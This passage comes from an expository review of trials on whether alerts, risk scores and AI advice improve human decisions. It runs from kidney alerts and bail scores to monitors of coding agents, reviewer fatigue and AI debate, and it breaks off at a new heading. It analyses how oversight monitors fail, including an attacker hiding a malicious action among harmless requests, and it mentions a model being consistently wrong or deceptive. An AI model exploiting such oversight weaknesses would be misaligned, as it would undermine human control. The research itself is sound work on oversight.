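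Recognising the condition more often had no measurable benefit. The same clinicians looked after patients in both groups, so they may have learned to look for kidney injury everywhere, which would have hidden some of the benefit. But a more basic problem is that acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment. Doctors who saw the alert knew that something was wrong but had to work out what to do, much as the Utrecht anaesthetists saw a risk figure without advice.

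Telling clinicians what to do has had mixed results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a bundle of recommended care in 2,208 patients in China. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injury, but the patients did no better. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports on a trial of a narrower alert in more than 5,000 patients, which appeared when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could make it worse. Doctors stopped these drugs more often, and outcomes improved in one subgroup. This is promising, though subgroup results often fail to replicate. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts, but less worsening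 of kidney injury.

### Doctors with a language model

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders scored the whole response, including the reasoning, without knowing which group it came from.

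The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. If the physicians could have gotten the same answers by asking GPT-4, a doctor who copied them would have outscored most of her colleagues.

That comparison somewhat favors the model. The 92% comes from three runs on the same six cases, using a prompt the researchers had already refined, and a busy doctor typing her own questions might have got worse answers. Still, every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived used the model, so lack of use can't explain the result. Goh and colleagues did not test why physicians gained so little from a model that outscored them.

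GPT-4 is now several generations old, and even with GPT-4 the result doesn't hold on every task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a similar trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic, so a trial in Kenya is more informative about ordinary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes how researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 primary care facilities to use the electronic record with or without help from a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinical officers did not. The trial found no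 serious harm from the tool.

After statistical adjustment the odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which points in the opposite direction from the raw percentages. Neither figure is strong evidence of a difference. Failures were so rare that any benefit could only be small in absolute terms. Even the most favourable end of the interval would mean about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

An earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records, also from 16 Kenyan clinics. The model's guidance on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. Yet reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these reached the final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, but in 118 encounters they fully removed a risk that had been in their first notes. The tool may therefore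 have prevented more harm than it caused, though these counts can't establish that, because one serious error can outweigh several minor corrections.

Training doctors about AI does not reliably protect them from bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half could consult a language model's normal suggestions, while the others saw suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six cases. Those who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. The course may still have given some protection, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

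### Risk scores in bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment is a points system that uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that a released defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula turns these scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

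A fair test of these decisions faces an awkward problem. If a defendant stays in jail because he can't pay, nobody finds out whether he would have offended if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that randomisation gets round this. Let *q* be the share of all defendants who would offend if released without bail. Let *a* be the share whom the judge releases and who offend, and *b* the share whom she releases and who don't. The judge's mistakes are the *a* harmful releases plus the harmless defendants on whom she imposed bail, who make up 1 − *q* − *b*. Her error rate is therefore

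*a* + 1 − *q* − *b*

Nobody can observe *q*, but random assignment makes it the same, on average, for cases with the score and cases without it. *q* cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can measure how much the score changed the error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

Ben-Michael and colleagues studied 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court official saw a risk score for a random half of cases. The official's decisions differed from the score's recommendation in 30% of cases when the score was hidden and about 25% when it was shown. Showing the score made no significant difference to the official's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The recommendations were harsher than the official's decisions, and following them automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail.

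Those were interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which are much the same. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For instance, among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, officials released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But providing the score did not significantly change the share of defendants who committed new crimes (28% with it, 27% without) or the time they spent in jail.

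This isn't a clear example of an accurate tool failing to help. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score was weak, since defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. They also estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect score for guiding bail decisions could have prevented very little crime.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from a newer trial in Utah, where judges were instead stricter than the score. The score recommended release without cash bail in roughly two-thirds of cases, but judges who couldn't see it released only 18% of defendants without cash bail, and judges who could see it released 24%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much one thinks unnecessary bail matters compared with new crime. Imai and colleagues repeated the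 comparison with many different weights, and decisions made with the score generally came out better as unnecessary bail was given more weight. For some weights, the data could not show which decisions were better.

### Which tools helped?

In a 2024 review, Ryan Han and colleagues found 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive result on their main outcome. That is a much higher share than the ten in 18 for clinical prediction rules. But selective publication may have inflated this figure too, and most of these trials measured how much doctors detected or how well they diagnosed rather than patients' health.

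Some of the contrast between the imaging tools and the rest comes from what researchers chose to measure. If Wilson and colleagues had chosen recorded diagnoses as their main outcome, the kidney alert would have counted as a success. The colonoscopy trials might look less impressive if they had been large and long enough to count cancers. MASAI is the best evidence that the choice of outcome doesn't explain the whole contrast, because its follow-up of interval cancers showed no sign that the gain in detection had a downside.

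Sánchez suggests another explanation: a doctor can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This is plausible, but no trial has tested it, and the older mammography software is a counterexample, since its marks were just as easy to look at and didn't help. Being easy to check probably doesn't help unless the tool is also right about a fair number of cases that people would otherwise miss.

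The imaging tools had two advantages. Double reading in MASAI's comparison group missed about a quarter of the cancers that came to light by the next round, so there was a lot left to find. A doctor who agreed with the software also knew what to do next, which was to call the woman back or deal with the growth. The kidney alert had the first advantage but not the second, and the bail decision in Wisconsin seems to have changed little whichever way it went.

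## How can an accurate tool leave decisions no better?

An oversight tool affects what happens only through the person using it. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a customer database. Preventing the deletion takes five steps, and a validation study measures only the first, which is the monitor flagging the command. The overseer must then see the flag, understand what is wrong, and reject a command she would otherwise have approved. Finally, her rejection must prevent the deletion, which it won't do if the agent has already run the command or gets the same result another way. If each step works 90% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, the tool prevents only 59% of the deletions she would otherwise have allowed.

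Each step between an accurate warning and a better decision can fail. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses in intensive care may face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and that some ignore alarms or turn them off. An overseer may read a warning about deleting remote branches without knowing whether anyone needs those branches. Or she may understand the problem but not know what to do about it, like the doctors in the kidney-alert and Utrecht trials. A monitor that reports only a high risk score could leave a user in the same position if she doesn't know which permission to withdraw or which file to restore.

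### When gains and losses cancel out

Even if the overseer acts on the tool, it may spoil as many decisions as it improves. Let *p* be the tool's accuracy, *r* the overseer's accuracy on cases where the tool is right, and *w* her accuracy on cases where it is wrong. Her overall accuracy with the tool is

*A* = *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*w*

An overseer who is right in 70% of cases on her own may do no better with a tool that is 85% accurate. If, with the tool, she is right in 75% of the cases it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, her accuracy is 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.40, or about 70%.

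Suppose that without the tool she scored 70% both on the cases it gets right and on the cases it gets wrong. The tool raises her accuracy by 5 points on the 85% of cases it gets right, a gain of 4.25 points overall, but lowers it by 30 points on the other 15%, a loss of 4.5 points. She could have scored 85% by always accepting the tool's answer, but she rejects a right answer on 21% of all cases and corrects a wrong one on 6%.

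Real overseers can show a similar pattern. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the AI's overall advice were right on 67.8% of the cases where the AI was right and 43.8% of those where it was wrong, for an overall accuracy of 61.8%. Other participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation of each. They were right on 77.4% and 35.4% of those cases respectively, for an overall accuracy of 66.9%. The fuller display helped mainly by making people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Both groups were still less accurate than if they had always agreed with the AI, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

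Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two partial assessments agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they saw the assessments agree. That didn't help them in this experiment but would often be sensible elsewhere, so the fuller display might be more useful in practice. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the advice improved on people's own judgment.

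How often people follow a tool is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. She scores 100% if she overrides it exactly when it is wrong, but 33% if she overrides it only when it is right.

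### When the tool and the overseer make the same mistakes

A tool can be accurate and still have little to add. Suppose an overseer working alone would catch 70 of 100 harmful actions. A monitor that catches 60 of the 100 adds nothing if she would have caught all 60 anyway. If the actions it catches are unrelated to the ones she catches, it should catch about 18 of the 30 she misses. The Rotterdam model for feverish children seems to have had little to add to what doctors already caught.

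People and AI systems seem to find some of the same cases hard. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. It took cases where one person, working without AI advice, disagreed with the AI, and checked what a second unaided person would have said. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. That 47% is low because the first person had answered all of those cases correctly, so none of them was impossible for humans.

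This matters for an overseer who hopes to catch the AI's mistakes. In the invented example, the overseer working alone scored 70% both on the cases the tool got right and on the cases it got wrong. A real overseer would probably have scored lower on the second kind. Some of her low accuracy on those cases with the tool would then be due to their difficulty rather than to the tool.

### Automation bias and unflagged cases

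Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to *commission errors*, in which people follow wrong advice, and *omission errors*, in which they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly unsafe for them. The software flagged the unsafe drug for three patients, flagged a safe drug instead for another three, and gave no alerts for the rest. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could check any drug in an on-screen reference book.

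Students missed the unsafe drug 49.1% of the time without alerts, 8.3% when the software flagged it, and 77.8% when the software flagged the wrong drug. They also withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of cases where it had a false alert, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. Students therefore seem to have checked drugs less carefully when the software didn't flag them, although the false alert may have contributed to the missed errors by making them think they had already found the problem.

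On these figures, omission errors would outweigh the software's benefits only if it flagged less than about 41% of unsafe drugs. This assumes that students would still miss 8.3% of the unsafe drugs it flagged and 77.8% of those it didn't, compared with 49.1% when unaided. Even if they missed every unsafe drug that had no flag, the software would only need to flag 56% to break even. If it flagged 90%, they would miss 15 to 18% of unsafe drugs. Automation bias alone is therefore unlikely to cancel the benefit of a sensitive monitor, provided that the harms it misses are no worse than the ones it catches. The calculation leaves out false alerts, which caused many mistakes in this experiment.

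A more reliable tool may make people less watchful. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case as normal. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility before it gave wrong ones.

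In a randomised experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. An approval screen that lets people accept with one click but requires them to explain a refusal would probably have a similar effect.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. But the bias also occurs in real care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis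 of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

Automation bias is hard to measure because an overseer who agrees with a wrong tool might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) therefore favours counting cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to the tool's wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) includes a measure of the opposite failure, where someone starts with a wrong answer and keeps it despite correct advice. Both measures require people to answer before they see the advice, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research showing that answering first makes people less prone to over-reliance. Such experiments will therefore probably understate how common over-reliance is when people see the advice straight away.

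Under-reliance can cause more errors than over-reliance. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice only 34% of the time when it was correct and resisted it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Correct advice contradicted them in 21% of all cases and wrong advice in 13%, so they rejected correct advice in about 14% of all cases and accepted wrong advice in about 3%. These people would have benefited from trusting the AI more, even if that made them follow more of its mistakes.

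### Confirmation bias

Giving overseers time to investigate may not prevent these two mistakes, because people tend to look for information that supports what they already believe, and to give it more weight than information that doesn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. It can make it hard for an overseer to abandon a tool's first answer, because she starts her investigation already half persuaded.

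In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants read GPT-4's answers, which were correct 75% of the time, and knew that they were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI. Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

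After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Paying some of them a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer did not prevent this rise. Their final accuracy was 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, while copying the AI would have given 75%.

These results fit confirmation bias, but another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong are ones where a web search also tends to mislead non-experts. Randomly assigning some participants to a group that never saw the AI's answer could have separated the two explanations. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people to work without AI, but didn't assign them randomly. This group scored 73%, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%, so the score is also weak evidence about whether the AI helped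 overall.

In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed participants AI-written arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on questions the AI got wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

### What false alarms do to an overseer

Accurate tools that look for rare events produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags nine harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so about 4% of its flags are correct. If reviewers have time to read 50 flags, choose them at random, and recognise 70% of the harmful actions they read, then on average they will read about two harmful actions and stop about 1.5 of the ten.

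The monitor still helps a lot. If the reviewers had read 50 of the 10,000 actions at random, they would have stopped about one harmful action in every 29 batches of this size. But 1.5 in ten is far below 90%, and improving the monitor's sensitivity barely narrows the gap. The table compares four invented monitors, with the same reviewers and the same 10,000 actions.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flags | Precision | Harmful actions stopped |
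|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 209 | 4% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2% | 210 | 5% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 59 | 15% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 8% | 809 | 1% | 0.4 |

When false alarms are cut to a quarter of their number, reviewers stop more than three times as many harmful actions. The monitor in the last row flags every harmful action, but reviewers stop the fewest with it because they rarely get to those flags. They would stop more if the monitor also ranked its flags well, so that they read the most suspicious ones first. With the first monitor, they could stop at most 6.3 harmful actions, even if they had time to read every flag.

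Low precision also limits what an overseer should do with a flag. Suppose that allowing a harmful action is 20 times as bad as stopping an action. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 5%. A flag from the first monitor raises that chance from 0.1% to about 4%, which is still too low to justify stopping the action without a closer look. An overseer who has no time for a closer look should therefore let the action through, as they would have done without the flag.

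Hospital alarms have similarly low precision. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that between 86% and 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false. Human-factors researchers have long known that false alarms make people stop using a warning system, even when it is right. The usual name for this in medicine is *alert fatigue*, and *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition: a decline in a doctor's response to one type of alert after repeated exposure. It also cites a study of two large hospitals in which doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

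Many alerts deserve to be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are fatigued. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two reasons clinicians might respond less to alerts. They may be overloaded, with too much to read to pick out what matters, or desensitised, so that an alert loses its effect as they get used to it. Removing uninformative alerts should help with overload, while changing how an alert looks might help with desensitisation.

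Ancker and colleagues tested these explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results favour overload over desensitisation, but clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, and the study tracked responses over time for only six reminders.

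People under a heavy alarm load keep responding, but they slow down more for some alarms than for others. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. About 128 extra alarms per hour slowed their response to high-severity alarms by one second, but only about five slowed their response to low-severity alarms by as much. Staff appear to have prioritised the alarms that mattered most, which they could do because the monitors ranked alarms by severity.

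### Does asking for more human review make a system less safe?

Reviewers might also become worse at judging flags as they read more of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for 125 actions by a coding agent. An AI model gives each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold goes to a reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one tires the reviewer.

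In the model, a reviewer who can handle 25 reviews before tiring lets the fewest dangerous actions through when she receives 64% of all actions. At that share, 42% of the dangerous actions get past both the AI and the reviewer, compared with 57% if she reviews everything. For a reviewer who can handle 50, the best share is 72%, at which 22% of the dangerous actions get past both, compared with 39% if she reviews everything. Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless requests. If the system sends most routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success.

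None of this comes from watching people review actions. Turan wrote the reference labels, AI models playing three different characters stood in for other reviewers, and the reviewer is a formula. Her reliability after *ℓ* reviews, with capacity *C*, is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. Her accuracy then drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Much of the result can be calculated by hand from this formula. With a capacity of 25 and 125 actions to review, she makes no mistakes on the first 25, gets steadily worse over the next 40, and misses 80% of the dangerous actions among the last 60. If dangerous actions are spread evenly, she misses about half of them. Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and calls for a study with real reviewers.

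The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who train a system to decide which cases to send to a human. Their human experts are also simulated, with accuracy that rises briefly as they warm up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues based the general shape on psychological research, but they chose the numbers themselves rather than fitting the curves to data from people doing the task.

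Experts at work can sustain their performance far better than these models assume. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall as they read 200 women's mammograms in a row. They became faster, and the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study that found a small drop in detection, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

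Very long shifts may be different. *Fatigue in radiology* cites a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between their first readings and the final ones rose from 1% earlier in the shift to 2% in the last two hours. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies with longer shifts and heavier workloads.

There is good evidence that tired reviewers make more mistakes, but little reason to think that their reliability falls sharply within 40 reviews. However, mammogram readers are specialists who choose their own breaks. Programmers who approve an agent's commands while doing something else may tire or lose interest much sooner, and no one knows how quickly their reliability declines.

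Turan's practical conclusion doesn't depend on fatigue, though. In the table of invented monitors, reviewers recognised 70% of the harmful actions they read about however many flags they received, yet the monitor that sent the most flags led to the fewest harmful actions being stopped. When reviewers can't tell which flags to read first, a fixed limit on reading time is enough to make extra flags harmful.

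### When a less accurate tool helps more

By the same reasoning, a mediocre tool can be worth having if it makes different mistakes from the overseer. The overseer in the earlier example catches 70 of 100 harmful actions. If a monitor also catches 70, including 68 of hers, it can add at most two. A monitor that catches only 40 can add 20 if she would miss half of them. Ranking the monitors by sensitivity would favour the first, even though the second can add more.

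To benefit from such differences, overseers have to act on them, and Berger and colleagues found that people mostly stick to their own answer when an AI disagrees. They propose that the person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. Let *h* be each person's accuracy and *p* the AI's. If all their errors are independent, the accuracy of this procedure is

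*hp* + *h*²(1 − *p*) + *hp*(1 − *h*)

In one of the ten datasets, people correctly judged whether book reviews were positive or negative 88% of the time, and the AI did so 84% of the time. If their errors were independent, the procedure would be right 95% of the time, even though the AI is less accurate than the people. Real errors overlap, so the actual benefit is smaller. The procedure was still more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Berger and colleagues calculated this by recombining existing judgments, so a trial in a working organisation could turn out differently. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

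The procedure depends on people being fairly good at the task themselves. In another of the datasets, people were right only 51% of the time when judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, while the AI was right 87% of the time. By the same formula, the procedure would be right about 70% of the time, far below the 87% people would get by always accepting the AI's answer.

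## Does watching AI systems debate make human judges more accurate?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the debater with the right answer should usually win, and developers could use the judges' verdicts to train AI systems to be honest.

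Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign that answer, and it is right half the time, so a judge who always believed the AI would score 50%. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct, so a judge who always believed it would be as accurate as the AI. Judges who score below this deference baseline would have made more correct decisions by always accepting the AI's answer.

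### What the debaters knew in the early experiments

In the first experiments with people, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked participants hard questions about long texts that they couldn't read in full. Seeing one or two rounds of argument did not make the participants' answers more accurate.

In later experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models also helped judges, and helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. A more capable consultant made judges less accurate, because they believed it more often even though it was still wrong half the time.

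Debaters in these experiments could quote evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of the benefit seems to come from fetching evidence rather than from exposing bad arguments. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from them. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy there, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Those conditions are closer to overseeing a coding agent, where the overseer can usually see all the code but may not understand it.

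### Debate compared with a single adviser

Carro and colleagues tested people without using a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror life. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In one statement, the government banned the flights, which held back an existing market, and in the other, it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. The debaters and the consultant were all copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic.

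Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, recruiting about 690 people online and keeping 507 after exclusions. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. In one experiment, the final question was about a different statement on the same subject, to test whether what people learned carried over. In two others, the judges then discussed the debate with other people or with two AI models, and the table shows their accuracy before that discussion.

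| What the judges saw | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related statement | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

(These group sizes add up to 493, slightly fewer than the reported total.)

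The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate was statistically significant, and the small fall with consultancy was not. These tests compare each group only with itself, so they don't establish that debate works better than consultancy. People might also improve because they think about the question a second time, and a group that starts low by chance will tend to do better on a second attempt. A fair test would compare the two groups directly, but Carro and colleagues don't report one for their human judges. They did run one for an AI judge and found no significant difference.

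In a rough comparison based on the reported figures, judges in the main debate group were 9 percentage points more accurate after the session than those in the consultancy group, with a 95% interval from 6 points worse to 24 points better. Comparing how much each group improved gives a larger difference of 19 points, but the debate group had started 10 points lower, with accuracy worse than guessing. Its headline gain was 16 points, while the two groups that saw the same kind of debate before a discussion improved by 11 and 4 points. Pooling these three groups gives an accuracy of 58.6% after debate, about 10 points above consultancy, with an interval from 2 points worse to 22 better.

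Debate probably helped more than consultancy, but the evidence is much weaker than the headline result suggests. Carro and colleagues describe assigning people at random to statements but not to the five experiments. The experiments also paid different rates, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The two groups differed most in how often judges abandoned a right answer. Four of the 38 judges who were right before the main debate switched to the wrong answer, compared with 18 of the 41 who were right before consultancy. Debate did no better at correcting mistakes. Of the judges who started out wrong, 35% switched to the right answer after debate and 41% after consultancy. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making judges more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

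Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy by combining judges' answers. They reanalyzed the answers of 216 people by sorting them into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate, and counting each answer as a vote weighted by the person's confidence. The group members never met or voted themselves. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so weighting by confidence added only two correct groups after the debate.

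Much of this improvement comes from voting itself. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

Individuals in the three pooled experiments were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it. By this formula, majorities of three would be right about 48% and 63% of the time, so voting would turn a 10-point gain into a 15-point one. This is an easy improvement if three judges are available, but voting would also help with any other tool that makes judges right more often than not. In the groups that discussed the debate with other people, confidence rose by a further 5 points but accuracy did not change.

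*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) directly compared debate with a single consultant, which Carro and colleagues did not do. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Judges questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, in 448 sessions of each kind.

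Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The 10-point difference in final accuracy was statistically significant and came mostly from judges with mainstream views, who scored 71% after debate and 56% after consultancy. Sceptical judges scored 69% and 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Debate again helped mainly by misleading fewer people. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. The rate at which judges corrected wrong answers did not differ significantly between the two, whatever their initial confidence. Finding the same pattern in two studies makes it more believable, but the 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than sessions with 896 different people would be. Rahman and colleagues also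 gave the AI models reference sources to cite, so some of the benefit may again have come from supplying evidence.

### What if the AI is usually right?

The consultants in both studies were wrong about half the time, and few people would choose to use such an unreliable adviser. Recchia and colleagues instead used AI models that answered 75% of the questions correctly, and told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

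In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave an answer, talked to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for as long as they liked, and then answered again. A randomly chosen half first read AI-written arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, still significantly below the AI's 75%. They correctly answered about 82% of the questions the AI got right and 38% of those it got wrong. So out of every 100 questions, they corrected about nine of the AI's mistakes and rejected about 13 of its right answers.

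Judges who had read both arguments scored 73%, and those who hadn't scored 69%. The planned tests showed no benefit from the arguments. Judges who had read them did better on questions the AI had got wrong, as noted in the previous section. This is encouraging, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. The arguments made judges less inclined to follow the AI in general, and there was no clear sign that judges resisted its wrong answers more than its right ones.

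Some of the corrections might not happen with a better model. In 72 cases, someone answered correctly although the AI had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions may not work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

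In their second experiment, described in the previous section, people checked GPT-4's answers online. Giving them a list of AI-written research questions didn't make them more accurate overall. It also didn't improve their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, as the opposing arguments had in the first experiment.

The list of research questions may have been part of the problem. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions for the 12 cases GPT-4 got wrong would steer a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). The second wave of 39 people, who could earn a bonus for right answers, showed no such difference. The result shows that this particular help was poor, but it is weaker evidence of what better help might achieve.

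### Why did an earlier experiment look better?

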